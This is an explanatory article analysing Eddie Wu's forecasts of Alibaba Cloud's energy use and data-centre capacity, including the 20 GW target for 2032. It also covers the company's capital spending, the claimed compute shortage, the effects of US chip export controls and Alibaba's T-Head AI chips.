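# Eddie Wu's forecasts of AI compute and energy growth at Alibaba Cloud

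## The forecasts of tenfold energy use and 20 gigawatts by 2032

Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming, 吴泳铭) is the chief executive of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company, and the head of its cloud-computing business, Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Cloud rents servers, storage and AI models to customers over the internet from data centres in China and abroad. In September 2026, Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* listed it as having 105 availability zones (groups of data centres with their own power supply) in 32 regions. Alibaba Cloud holds about 40% of China's AI cloud market, according to Goldman Sachs conference notes summarised in 李's *高盛坚定看好阿里*.

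On 24 September 2025, Wu said that the energy consumption of Alibaba Cloud's data centres would grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032. On 22 September 2026, he set a target of more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, but on 19 November he told analysts that the target might come down, as reported in 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. The two figures measure different things, and Wu has not said that they are equivalent.

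A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, a unit for the rate at which a data centre draws electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy. A data centre that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. Operators describe their sites in gigawatts or megawatts because the power connection and the cooling limit how much equipment a building can hold.

Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, cannot be calculated directly from either number, because chips differ in how much work they do per watt. The research group Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the size of an Alibaba data centre in Hebei province. Its *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts the site at 169 megawatts of power for computing equipment and the computing output of about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is more than five kilowatts per H100's worth of output, while the H100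 itself is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, excluding the rest of the server. Epoch AI thinks the site runs on the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

Cooling and power conversion also use electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Alibaba Group's *Green cloud computing* gives an annual average PUE of 1.187 for the data centres that Alibaba Cloud built itself. The company has set a ceiling of 1.3 for them.

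### The statement of September 2025

Wu made the tenfold forecast near the end of his keynote at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. According to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he says that demand for AI infrastructure has exceeded expectations and that the company's three-year, RMB 380 billion investment plan will have "more to follow". He then says he expects that "the energy consumption of Alibaba Cloud's global data centers will grow tenfold" by 2032 compared with 2022, which he calls the first year of the generative AI era (OpenAI released ChatGPT that November). He describes this growth as part of "our long-term planning" and links it to the arrival of artificial superintelligence, his term for AI that surpasses humans and improves itself.

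The figure was a planning assumption in a speech, with no budget or yearly milestones. Alibaba's own English account of the event, *Alibaba Cloud's Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), repeats the promise to spend more than RMB 380 billion but omits the tenfold forecast.

The Chinese wording is a little looser than the English. In its account of the speech, the news site 环球网 uses the phrase 能耗规模提升10倍, roughly "raise the scale of energy consumption 10 times". 能耗 means energy consumption, which suggests terawatt-hours over a year, but 规模, "scale", is vaguer, and Wu used the same word a year later for gigawatts. Energy is still the better reading. Two months after the speech, Alibaba Cloud presented a scheme at the COP30 climate conference for matching computing to the electricity supply, and 环球网's *阿里云"算电协同" 2.0,助力破解能源"不可能三角"难题* described the problem it addressed as energy consumption growing tenfold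 by 2032. A brief report of the keynote by TechNode, a technology news site, also referred to energy and gave the 2022 baseline.

The phrase 提升10倍 has a second ambiguity. Read strictly, it means a rise *by* ten times, to eleven times the starting point, but in ordinary use it often means a rise *to* ten times. Over a decade, the difference in annual growth is small. Tenfold growth requires about 26% a year, or a doubling every three years, while elevenfold growth requires 27%.

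Three of the ten years had already passed when Wu spoke. If energy use grew by a steady 26% a year, it would have doubled by 2025 and would then have to grow fivefold in the seven years to 2032.

### From energy to data-centre scale

Reports soon began to treat energy, capacity and compute as interchangeable. The 环球网 account of the speech already described a tenfold rise in energy consumption in one place and a tenfold expansion of compute in another. Energy use and compute can both grow tenfold only if chips get no more efficient between 2022 and 2032.

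Alibaba itself made the larger shift on its earnings call of 13 May 2026. Gary Yu, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how much capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips) the company would need to meet demand. VectorShift's English transcript attributes the answer to Wu. In the interpreter's version, Alibaba needs ten times its 2022 data-centre infrastructure by 2033.

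Wu's reasoning is easier to follow in the Chinese, which 業績會第一現場 includes in *阿里巴巴2026財年Q4業績直播(即時傳譯)*. He starts from Alibaba's five-year target of roughly ten times the external cloud revenue of 2022 and 2023, before large AI models took off. By what he calls a rough calculation, supporting that revenue would take at least ten times the data-centre assets that Alibaba Cloud held at the time. He concludes that the scale of the data centres it has to build is "basically" more than ten times that of 2022. At the end of the answer he restates this as ten times the 2022 scale, so he was using "growth of ten times" and "ten times the size" to mean the same thing. That favours the tenfold reading of the 2025 speech over the elevenfold one.

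The Chinese answer does not mention 2033, and the interpreter may have misheard "2023", which it does mention. Before the questions began, Alibaba's head of investor relations had told listeners that the original language would prevail over the interpretation, but the English version was the one that spread. DIGITIMES Asia's *Alibaba faces mounting margin pressure as AI investments accelerate* reports a forecast of "10 times the amount of data center infrastructure" by 2033. KrASIA's *Alibaba's AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline* reports a forecast that demand for compute infrastructure will reach ten times the 2022 level, but gives no end date.

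Wu's May answer is thus a different forecast from the one in the speech, although both use the same multiple and base year. It concerns physical infrastructure and assumes that revenue grows in proportion to it. That assumption may not hold, because Wu said on the same call that a server earns more when Alibaba uses it to sell access to AI models than when it rents out the raw computing power, and that the business of selling model access was growing very fast. If so, revenue could grow tenfold with less than ten times the infrastructure.

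### The 20-gigawatt target

Wu gave the plan a target in gigawatts at the next Apsara Conference. According to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026), he announced that Alibaba would expand its investment in AI infrastructure with partners, aiming for the global data centres operated by Alibaba Cloud (阿里云运营的) to exceed 20 GW in scale by 2032. China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026) gives "scale" as "capacity", which is the natural reading of a figure in gigawatts. Wu does not compare the 20 GW with 2022 or express it as a multiple of an earlier size in either report.

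The word "operated" matters because Alibaba does not own everything it runs. In May Wu had listed several ways to expand besides building: leasing computing capacity and booking the rent as an operating expense, building centres jointly with other companies, and selling those companies servers with chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design company. 中金在线's *高盛：阿里巴巴-W(09988)赋能并拓展智能体时代 维持云业务收入增长预测* (2026) reported that a Goldman Sachs research note also described the 20 GW as supported by Alibaba Cloud and its partners. Servers that Alibaba Cloud runs in a leased building presumably count towards the target. It is less clear whether servers that Alibaba sells to another operator count, and Wu did not specify this in his announcement.

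Wu also did not say whether the 20 GW is the power drawn by whole sites or by the computing equipment alone. If it covers whole sites, a PUE of 1.187 would leave about 16.8 GW for the equipment. If it covers only the equipment, the sites would need about 23.7 GW from the grid. Leased sites add to the uncertainty, since the 1.187 average covers only the centres Alibaba Cloud built.

Twenty gigawatts of capacity running continuously would use 175 TWh a year, or about 208 TWh if the 20 GW covers only the computing equipment. Actual consumption would be lower because operators keep reserve capacity, take equipment down for maintenance and fill new halls gradually. At an average load of 70%, for example, 20 GW of site capacity would use about 123 TWh a year.

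This is also why tenfold capacity need not mean tenfold energy use. Suppose, for illustration, that Alibaba Cloud had 2 GW in 2022 and ran it at 50% load on average, and that it runs 20 GW at 70% in 2032. Capacity would have grown tenfold and energy use fourteenfold. Improvements in PUE could change the result much less, since going from 1.187 to a perfect 1.0 would cut a site's electricity use by only 16% for the same computing load.

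### The 2022 baseline

If 20 GW were exactly ten times the 2022 figure, Alibaba Cloud would have had 2 GW in 2022, and Wu's 2026 announcement would have restated in gigawatts a plan he had already disclosed. If the 2022 figure was 1 GW, he had doubled the plan in a year, and if it was 3 GW, he had cut it by a third.

Alibaba's published environmental figures do not establish the 2022 baseline. The company's green computing page gives the average PUE and the share of clean electricity (73.6% at self-built centres and 40.8% at leased ones), but not total electricity use. A total for 2022 would allow a rough test of the baseline. Two gigawatts at full load comes to 17.5 TWh a year, so any total above that would rule out a baseline as low as 2 GW.

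Estimates of Alibaba Cloud's present size offer an indirect check. 叶 (2026) reported in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* that Goldman Sachs puts it at about 5 to 6 GW. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW"找工作* gives a wider range of 4 to 6 GW, from Goldman and other institutions. If Alibaba Cloud had 2 GW in 2022 and grew 26% a year, it would have reached 5.0 GW in 2026, the middle of the wider range and the bottom of the narrower one. At the same growth rate, 4 to 6 GW today would mean 1.6 to 2.4 GW in 2022.

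The fit is suggestive, but it depends on steady growth, and growth was probably not steady. Alibaba announced its RMB 380 billion plan only in February 2025. If capacity grew more slowly before then, the 2022 figure would be higher for the same capacity today. At 15% a year, 4 to 6 GW in 2026 would mean 2.3 to 3.4 GW in 2022, and 20 GW would be less than ten times that, though Wu's "more than" allows for a larger total. The figures also differ in scope. Wu's base in May was the data-centre assets that Alibaba Cloud *held* in 2022, while the September target covers everything it will *operate* in 2032, so some of the apparent growth could come from leased and shared sites.

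A baseline of about 2 GW is therefore plausible, and no more than that.

### The pace of building

Reaching 20 GW from 5 or 6 GW in six years means adding an average of 2.3 to 2.5 GW a year. From 4 GW, the average would be nearly 2.7 GW. Yet according to 叶, Goldman calculated that the expansion means 1 to 2 GW of new capacity a year and RMB 200 billion to 300 billion in annual capital expenditure for Alibaba. Starting from 5 or 6 GW, even 2 GW a year for six years would bring Alibaba Cloud to only 17 or 18 GW.

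The most likely explanation is that Goldman's range describes the near term. The Chinese phrase is 未来数年, "the next several years", and the bank's capital expenditure forecasts in the same article extend only to the 2029 fiscal year. To grow from 5.5 GW to 20 GW in 2032 at a steady rate, Alibaba Cloud would have to grow 24% a year. It would add about 1.3 GW in the first year, 1.6 GW in the second and 2.0 GW in the third, which is almost exactly Goldman's range, and 3.9 GW in the last year.

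The 1 to 2 GW may also cover only what Alibaba pays for itself. Goldman sets the figure beside Alibaba's own capital expenditure and expects the company to combine building, partnerships that tie up less capital, and leasing. Analysts at Citi explicitly assume that partners will share the cost. If so, partners and landlords would supply the missing few hundred megawatts to 1.5 GW a year. The two explanations could both be true, and 叶's account of the note does not give a year-by-year path that would distinguish them.

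The growth rate is less striking than the total, because the whole industry is expected to grow almost as fast. Goldman expects the world's data-centre capacity to rise from about 103 GW in 2025 to 273 GW in 2030, a forecast it raised from 217 GW in November 2026, according to 中金在线's *海外研选* (2026). That is nearly 22% a year. If Alibaba Cloud grew at 24% a year, it would have about 13 GW in 2030, or just under 5% of the world total, up from a little over 4% in 2026. Most of its added capacity would therefore only match the industry's growth.

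The American companies are working on a larger scale. 钛媒体 cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft plans 38 GW by 2032, and says Amazon's cloud business disclosed that it had added 3.8 GW in a single year. On the steady-growth path, Alibaba Cloud would have to add that much in 2032 alone and build nearly half of its new capacity in the last two years before the deadline.

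## Why Wu says computing capacity falls short of demand

Wu justifies the build-out by saying that customers already want more computing capacity than Alibaba Cloud can install. If he is right, the business can grow only as fast as it adds servers, and extra orders would only add to the backlog.

The argument began with a spending plan that Alibaba announced on its earnings call of 20 February 2025. The company said it would spend more on AI and cloud computing in the next three years than it had in the previous ten, according to MarketBeat (2025). Later that month, it put the three-year figure at RMB 380 billion.

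The shortage became a central topic on the call of 25 November 2025. In Benzinga's *Alibaba Q2 FY25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), a Morgan Stanley analyst asks whether cloud growth will keep accelerating, and Wu answers that Alibaba cannot deploy new servers fast enough to keep pace with orders. He then tells a Goldman Sachs analyst that RMB 380 billion "might be on the small side", and that he would not rule out spending more if suppliers could deliver. He expected AI resources to remain short for three years. Alibaba was still cautious in its guidance. Morningstar noted that it told investors to expect "high" cloud growth in the coming quarters, where it had previously spoken of "accelerating" growth. Cloud growth rose from 34% in that quarter to 53% a year later.

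In August 2026, Wu also argued that Alibaba could gain market share quickly only by building AI computing centres. He called AI cloud an asset-heavy business, 叶 reports, because every way of earning money from AI, from software subscriptions to renting out chips, depends on these centres. His argument is strongest while capacity is scarce, since customers then go to whichever provider has free servers. Once capacity is plentiful, price and model quality would matter more.

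At the Apsara Conference in September, where he set the 20 GW target, Wu described a worldwide shortage of computing capacity. He said the industry's medium- and long-term demand far exceeded its ability to supply, and that a global shortage in the data-centre supply chain was limiting how fast capacity could grow. On the call of 19 November 2026, he said global demand would exceed supply for the next several years, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026). A year earlier he had expected the shortage to last three years, so its end was apparently no nearer. 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求 国内近两年尤其紧缺* (2026) reports that he expected the next two years to be especially tight in China.

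### From orders to servers and revenue

An order brings in revenue only when a server is running to fill it. That server needs processors, memory, storage and space in a finished data centre, and the scarcest of these limits how fast orders can be filled.

On the November 2025 call, Wu said chip factories and the makers of DRAM (a server's working memory), storage and central processors (CPUs) could not keep up. He thought they would need at least two or three years to expand production. He also mentioned how fast Alibaba could build data centres and bring new servers into service. He did not mention electricity, although he had made his tenfold forecast in terms of energy two months earlier. The September 2026 statement did not name a particular part.

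Alibaba's staff are more specific, but they emphasize different constraints. An Alibaba Cloud employee told 叶 that demand for the company's supernodes, many AI chips linked to work as one large computer, exceeded supply and that Alibaba built them whenever it had the chips. This suggests that chips are the tightest constraint. Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centres, put more weight on construction, saying at the Ulanqab site in August 2026 that almost no chip was idle and that finishing data centres faster would create more value for customers.

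Alibaba's accounts support part of Wu's explanation. Alibaba (2026) reported that capital expenditure rose 75% in the June 2026 quarter, partly because a broad range of chip components cost more and partly because it was adding CPUs for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The higher prices are better evidence of a parts shortage than Wu's description of one, since Alibaba gains nothing by paying more. They also mean that the amount of equipment Alibaba bought rose by less than 75%.

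Wu explained on the November 2025 call how Alibaba rations servers when they are short. Training the company's own foundation models comes first, because better models attract new customers and uses. Inference on Bailian, Alibaba's platform for selling access to models, is also a high priority, because it can keep a server busy around the clock. Among outside customers, those who use storage, databases and other cloud services rank above those who only rent a chip for simple inference.

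Alibaba causes some of the shortage that outside customers experience, because its own models and apps, which are not yet profitable, add to the demand for capacity. In the September 2026 quarter, its AI labs and applications business lost RMB 10.5 billion on revenue of RMB 4.4 billion, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). The loss grew partly because of rising inference costs for the Qwen app, Alibaba's consumer assistant. The app does use computing capacity, but that use is weaker evidence of a market than an order from a paying customer.

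The revenue a new server brings in depends on how it is used. Wu declined to give analysts a ratio of revenue to capital expenditure, saying that Alibaba used its servers in too many ways for the figure to be stable. 饶 reports that Wu has since said that capital expenditure has to come before growth and that Alibaba expects to recover its investment in AI computing within three years.

A company can have negative cash flow for years even if its servers have a three-year payback. Suppose that each year's servers return a third of their cost annually for five years, starting the year after purchase. If spending grows 60% a year, cash from earlier servers covers only half of the spending on new ones. Each server is profitable, but the company needs outside money or savings until spending slows.

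### Results for the September 2026 quarter

Revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% from a year earlier to RMB 61.0 billion, and revenue from external customers rose 64%. 陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%，下一代超节点产品计划明年一季度推出*, reports that recurring external revenue, which excludes sales of computing equipment, rose 67%, so one-off hardware deals did not cause the acceleration. Alibaba has included T-Head in the cloud segment since the June quarter, but it restated the earlier figures to match, so this change did not cause the acceleration either.

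AI products brought in RMB 17.9 billion, up from RMB 12.4 billion in the previous quarter. They now provide 49% of recurring external revenue.

These figures show that there is demand for the servers Alibaba is installing. Customers paid for much more computing than a year before, and the segment's adjusted operating margin rose to 14.5% from about 10%, even though components had become more expensive. That would have been difficult if much of Alibaba's equipment had been idle.

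Alibaba's revenue figures count only the orders it filled, so they do not measure unmet demand. A cloud company with exactly enough servers for its customers could have reported the same growth. To show how large the shortage is, Alibaba would have to publish its backlog of orders, how long customers wait, or how many it turns away. The 45% rise in AI product revenue in three months also shows that Alibaba's computing capacity was growing quickly, unless it raised prices or shifted servers from other work.

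An increase in customers' prepayments for cloud services also fits Wu's account, though it doesn't prove it. 陈 reports that the increase limited the free cash outflow, which was RMB 34.5 billion. Customers who fear they will be left without capacity have a reason to pay early, but they may also do so for a discount or under a long-term contract.

Alibaba's capital expenditure of RMB 50.5 billion, up 60%, is better evidence of the company's confidence than of customer demand. It was also below the June quarter's RMB 67.7 billion. Alibaba attributes part of the variation to the timing of purchases, so a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend.

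### Paying for the build-out

Published totals for the RMB 380 billion plan seem to conflict. In November 2025, Alibaba said it had spent about RMB 120 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over four quarters. 叶 put the total under the plan at RMB 190 billion by the end of June 2026. Adding spending from only two later quarters (October to December 2025 and April to June 2026) to the RMB 120 billion gives RMB 217 billion.

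The starting dates explain most of the difference. Alibaba's four quarters began in October 2024, before the plan existed. Counting from April 2025, the first full quarter after the announcement, gives a total that fits:

| Quarter | Capital expenditure (RMB billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | Company results |
| July–September 2025 | about 31.5 | Calculated from the 60% rise a year later |
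| October–December 2025 | 29.0 | Company results |
| January–March 2026 | about 23 | Remainder of the RMB 190 billion total |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | Company results |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | Company results |

On this count, Alibaba had spent about RMB 240 billion by the end of September 2026, or 63% of the plan in half the time. The figure for AI and cloud alone is probably somewhat lower, because the quarterly numbers cover the whole group. At the average rate of the last two quarters, Alibaba would spend the remaining RMB 140 billion by the spring of 2027, most of a year early. This pace supports Wu's remark that the plan was on the small side.

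Alibaba's operations generated RMB 15.7 billion in cash in the September 2026 quarter, less than a third of its capital expenditure. The company has drawn on its savings to help cover the gap, and its cash and other liquid investments fell from RMB 560 billion at the end of 2025 to RMB 475 billion six months later. It has also raised money from investors. In its results for the December 2025 quarter, Alibaba (2026) reported net proceeds of RMB 21 billion from convertible notes and RMB 11 billion from exchangeable bonds over nine months. In August 2026, it sold new shares for HK$80 billion (roughly RMB 70 billion) and said that all of it would go into AI, mainly infrastructure. The sale raised nearly as much as the company's negative free cash flow for the June and September quarters, which totaled RMB 79 billion.

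Leasing and partnerships reduce what Alibaba pays up front. In the December 2025 quarter, its running costs included higher fees for bandwidth and co-location (space in other companies' data centres) as its cloud business grew. Capital expenditure therefore understates the growth in capacity that Alibaba Cloud operates.

Analysts expected Alibaba's spending to keep rising after the 20 GW announcement. Goldman Sachs forecast capital expenditure of RMB 209 billion in the fiscal year to March 2027, then RMB 243 billion and RMB 260 billion in the following two years, 叶 reports. Goldman thought Alibaba could manage this with e-commerce profits, growing cloud profits, existing cash and new financing. Citi raised its forecasts to RMB 258 billion for 2027, RMB 283 billion for 2028 and RMB 282 billion for 2029. Its 2029 forecast was 57% higher than before.

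Goldman's forecast for the first fiscal year already looks low. Alibaba spent RMB 118 billion in the first half, so the forecast leaves only about RMB 45 billion for each remaining quarter, less than Alibaba spent in either of the first two. The forecasts for later years are harder to judge because both banks published them before Wu said in November, after new US chip rules, that Alibaba might reduce its long-term construction targets and overall investment plan.

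Wu expects the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. In the results, chief financial officer Toby Xu said Alibaba would invest prudently according to market conditions and aim to restore positive free cash flow as early as possible, but he gave no date.

### Scarcity and the fear of a bubble

A company that sells computing capacity benefits when customers believe that capacity is scarce. Scarcity supports prices, encourages customers to commit early and helps persuade shareholders to accept negative cash flow. Wu therefore has a motive to claim a shortage, though this does not make the claim false. Rising component prices give it some independent support, but the evidence for a large order queue and almost no idle chips comes from statements by Alibaba's executives.

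The longer-term doubt is whether demand will fill 20 GW. 钛媒体 headlined its analysis of the target, in rough translation, "Wu Yongming first has to find work for the 20 GW". Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had raised a similar worry about the industry in March 2025, a month after the RMB 380 billion plan. He warned of the beginnings of a bubble in data-centre construction, with developers raising money for projects before they had customers.

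On the November 2025 call, Wu said he did not see much of an AI bubble problem over the next three years. He argued that models were still improving with scale and that nobody in the industry had reached a limit. He said demand would keep growing because better models could take on more tasks and companies were using them more deeply in their operations. He added that the large American cloud companies were running their graphics processors (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) at full capacity, including chips three to five years old. Caixin's *Alibaba Scales Back Retail Spending, Dismisses AI Bubble Fears* (2025) led with his answer on the bubble.

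Wu's best evidence is that old GPUs are still fully used, since in a glut operators would switch off the oldest and least efficient chips first. But full use does not show that the work is profitable, because a company can keep its chips running by offering cheap or free services.

Wu and Tsai need not disagree. Tsai objected to building without customers, and Wu says Alibaba has more orders than its servers can fill. That answers Tsai's objection for the servers Alibaba is installing now, but not for most of the capacity planned for 2032, which Alibaba has to plan and finance well before customers order it. Wu's three-year horizon ends in late 2028, and if capacity grows steadily to 20 GW, more than half of the growth would come after that.

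Wu aims for more than $100 billion in revenue from external cloud customers in 2030, at a profit margin above 20%. In November 2026 he kept that goal but lowered his forecast for cloud growth in the next fiscal year to 30–45%. Recurring external revenue was running at about $22 billion a year in the September quarter, judging by the share that AI products contributed. It would have to grow by about 48% a year to reach $100 billion in 2030, or somewhat less if equipment sales count towards the goal. Growth in the latest quarter was well above that rate, but the forecast for next fiscal year is below it, so Alibaba would have to make up the difference from 2028 onwards.

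## Chip supply, US export controls and Alibaba's own chips

Alibaba can import AI chips, use chips designed in China, or rent chips in other companies' data centres abroad. US export controls require a licence to supply certain buyers with advanced chips or access to them, and they limit all three options to some degree.

US export controls had already changed Alibaba's plans in November 2023, when the company dropped the spin-off of its cloud business, saying that new restrictions on advanced chips had made the business's prospects uncertain. In August 2025, Wu told analysts that Alibaba's fallback plan for changes in chip supply and policy was to build a more varied supply with different partners. By November 2026, Alibaba's main plan was to use its own chips.

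### Imported chips

The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them, and to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Nvidia then made an even slower chip, the H20, which Epoch AI thinks Alibaba uses in Hebei. The Trump administration later approved some sales to China of the H200, which is much faster than the H20 but not Nvidia's best.

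Those approvals no longer help Alibaba. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it is "no longer shipping" chips including the H200. Nvidia has taken a harder line on China since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November.

Alibaba keeps the chips it already has, and they last longer than accountants assume. On the August 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Toby Xu said that Nvidia V100 chips bought in 2018 and A100 chips bought in 2020 were still running at close to full load, according to 李's *阿里电话会：AI年化收入突破495亿*. US export controls therefore stop this stock from growing but do not quickly shrink it.

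### Remote access and the rule of 16 November 2026

Remote access let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips that they could not buy. They rented chips that a company outside China owned and kept in a data centre abroad, and they sent their data and programs there over the internet. Some US policymakers called this a loophole.

On 16 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce released an interim rule to close a loophole in its export controls. According to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, chipmakers and exporters now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Large data centres also need a licence to offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers.

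US agencies use interim rules to put requirements into effect before they settle the final text, so reports that call this rule a draft understate its force. The department can still amend the rule, but Ganglani says companies need the export licences now. The rule requires licences rather than banning exports, so its effect depends largely on how many applications the department approves.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as a "large" data centre and "substantial" computing power. Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, an investor newsletter, describes it as covering some overseas deals that give large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. A start-up that rents a few servers may well fall outside the rule, but it would probably cover a company training a model the size of Alibaba's.

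The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to Chan. If Chinese companies lost all of it, they would need 50% more compute from their other sources. This is an upper limit on the loss, since the Commerce Department may grant some licences and the rule may not cover smaller rentals. The estimate is for the whole country, and Alibaba's own dependence could be higher or lower.

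The rule also affects Alibaba as a company that rents out computing power. It runs data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries on the list. Wu told analysts that Alibaba needed more time to assess the effect on its overseas cloud business, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正在评估算力出口规则对海外云业务的影响* (2026). The day after the rule came out, Caixin reported that Alibaba Cloud planned to build data centres around the world over the next year, especially in Hong Kong. The United States treats Hong Kong like mainland China for chip exports, so new AI centres there would probably have to run on Chinese chips.

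### Wu's revision of the plan

Wu responded to the rule on the 19 November earnings call. He said that computing policies had changed greatly in regions around the world and that this would affect Alibaba Cloud's data centre construction. 钛媒体 reports that, on a preliminary assessment, the target of more than 20 GW by 2032 might come down and capital expenditure might be somewhat lower. At the same time, Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing and its supply chain.

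He did not give a new target. If, for example, Alibaba Cloud lost one year of growth to the chip shortage, it would reach about 16 GW in 2032 instead of 20 GW, assuming growth of 24% a year.

Wu also said that cloud revenue might grow by 30% to 45% in the next fiscal year, from April 2027 to March 2028, before growth returned to 50% or more in 2028. The lower range was new. China Merchants Securities International, a broker, says that Alibaba cut its guidance from more than 50%, and Caixin also describes a cut. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) says that the growth target "remains" 30% to 45%, but "remains" is most likely a translation error, because the same reporter's Chinese account for Yicai says only that the target falls in that range.

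The new range would leave cloud revenue at the end of the fiscal year 3% to 13% lower than growth of exactly 50% would. If the forecast holds, the recovery cannot come in the first three months of 2028, because they are part of the slower fiscal year. Yicai Global puts the recovery in the second half of 2028.

The accounts also conflict on when spending will peak. Yicai Global writes that Alibaba is moving past its period of heaviest investment in AI infrastructure. According to 钛媒体, Wu said the peak would come in 2027 and early 2028, as T-Head's supply increased. The second account fits the rest of the call much better. Alibaba plans to mass-produce a new chip in 2027, Caixin reports that the company will invest heavily to expand chip output, and Wu does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of 2028. Yicai Global mentions the end of heavy investment alongside an improvement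 in profit margins by 2028, so it may have reported a remark about 2028 as if it described the present.

Alibaba's capital expenditure may be lower than the company planned in September and still rise from today's level to a peak.

The possible cut is harder to reconcile with Wu's statement that Alibaba's long-term plan for 2030 had always relied on T-Head's supply of Chinese chips for its AI infrastructure. If so, a US rule on foreign chips should have little effect on the long-term target. A partial explanation may be that Alibaba expected to use American chips in its overseas centres, which the worldwide 20 GW figure includes, even if it planned to use its own in China. The plan could also rely on T-Head for 2030 and still need foreign chips in 2027.

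The revision gives some support to Wu's claim that supply limits Alibaba's growth, because losing access to some chips would not slow sales if the company had spare servers. But a new regulation is a convenient explanation for a lower forecast, and analysts cannot easily check how much of the slowdown the regulation caused.

### T-Head's Zhenwu chips

T-Head designs processors, networking chips and storage chips as well as the Zhenwu AI chips. It had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu chips by April 2026. More than 650 customers had used them by early August, 李 reports, and Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong.

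Alibaba's current AI chip is the Zhenwu M890. Alibaba Cloud began renting out M890 supernodes in August, and Wu said in November that they were in commercial use at scale. The next model, the V900, has three times the M890's computing performance, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026). Wu also named a successor, the J900, in the prepared remarks published by 中财网.

| Chip | Status in November 2026 | Alibaba's schedule |
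|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu M890 | On sale in supernodes since August | Full rollout in 2026 |
| Zhenwu V900 | Announced in September | Mass production in the first quarter of 2027, supernode clusters in commercial use at scale in the second |
| J900 | Planned | Mass production in 2028 |

*阿里2027财年第二季度财报* (杨, 2026), one summary of the results, dates the V900 supernode to the first quarter of 2027. That date is for the product launch, while Wu's date, a quarter later, is for large-scale use.

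Supernodes matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Alibaba says an M890 supernode can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 2 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so it would take 15 of them just to hold the model, before using any memory for users' requests. The chips must also exchange data for every token (a small unit of text that a model reads or writes), and a slow connection would leave them idle. According to 李, the M890 supernode already serves Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

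That is good evidence that the M890 works for inference, or running finished models. The evidence for the V900 is weaker because the chip is not yet in mass production. Wu has called it the most powerful AI chip in China, but the threefold improvement is Alibaba's own figure and compares the chip only with its predecessor. Customers also need more than computing performance. Memory speed often limits inference, and training depends heavily on how well thousands of chips work together.

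Alibaba plans V900 clusters of up to 500,000 chips each, nearly as many as T-Head had shipped across all Zhenwu models by April 2026.

### Training on Chinese chips

定焦One, a Chinese business publication, notes that Chinese AI companies have usually trained their models on foreign chips and run them on Chinese ones. Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips because a company can divide users' requests among many separate groups of chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks and must repeatedly combine their results, so a slow link or a faulty chip can hold up the whole run. Engineers also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

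Wu says Alibaba has begun to change this pattern. In the November remarks, he said Qwen was already training its next generation of models on T-Head's chips. He did not say whether it was using them for the whole training process or only for some stages, which differ greatly in how much compute they need.

Accounts also differ on what the chips can do now. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that T-Head's current chips "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of very large models. Yicai Global reports that Alibaba expects its chips to reach that point by the first quarter of 2027. Mass production of the V900 begins in the same quarter, so the 2027 date may refer to when Alibaba will have enough of the new chips, and Wu's claim may refer to what the M890 can do in principle. A Qwen model trained entirely on T-Head chips, with published details of the training run, would be much stronger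 evidence for either claim.

Wu said it was too early to know how the US restrictions would affect the Qwen models. He added that Alibaba would have more control over how quickly it developed new models once T-Head's production had increased in 2027 or 2028. This implies that chip supply currently limits the pace of development.

### How many chips T-Head can supply

Wu expects the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips to come from T-Head after 2027. Yicai Global reports that T-Head's best chips will go first to Alibaba's own model development and to close partners. Alibaba will buy a wider range of chips for inference, including some from other Chinese manufacturers. Ordinary cloud customers may therefore wait longer for the V900 than its production date suggests.

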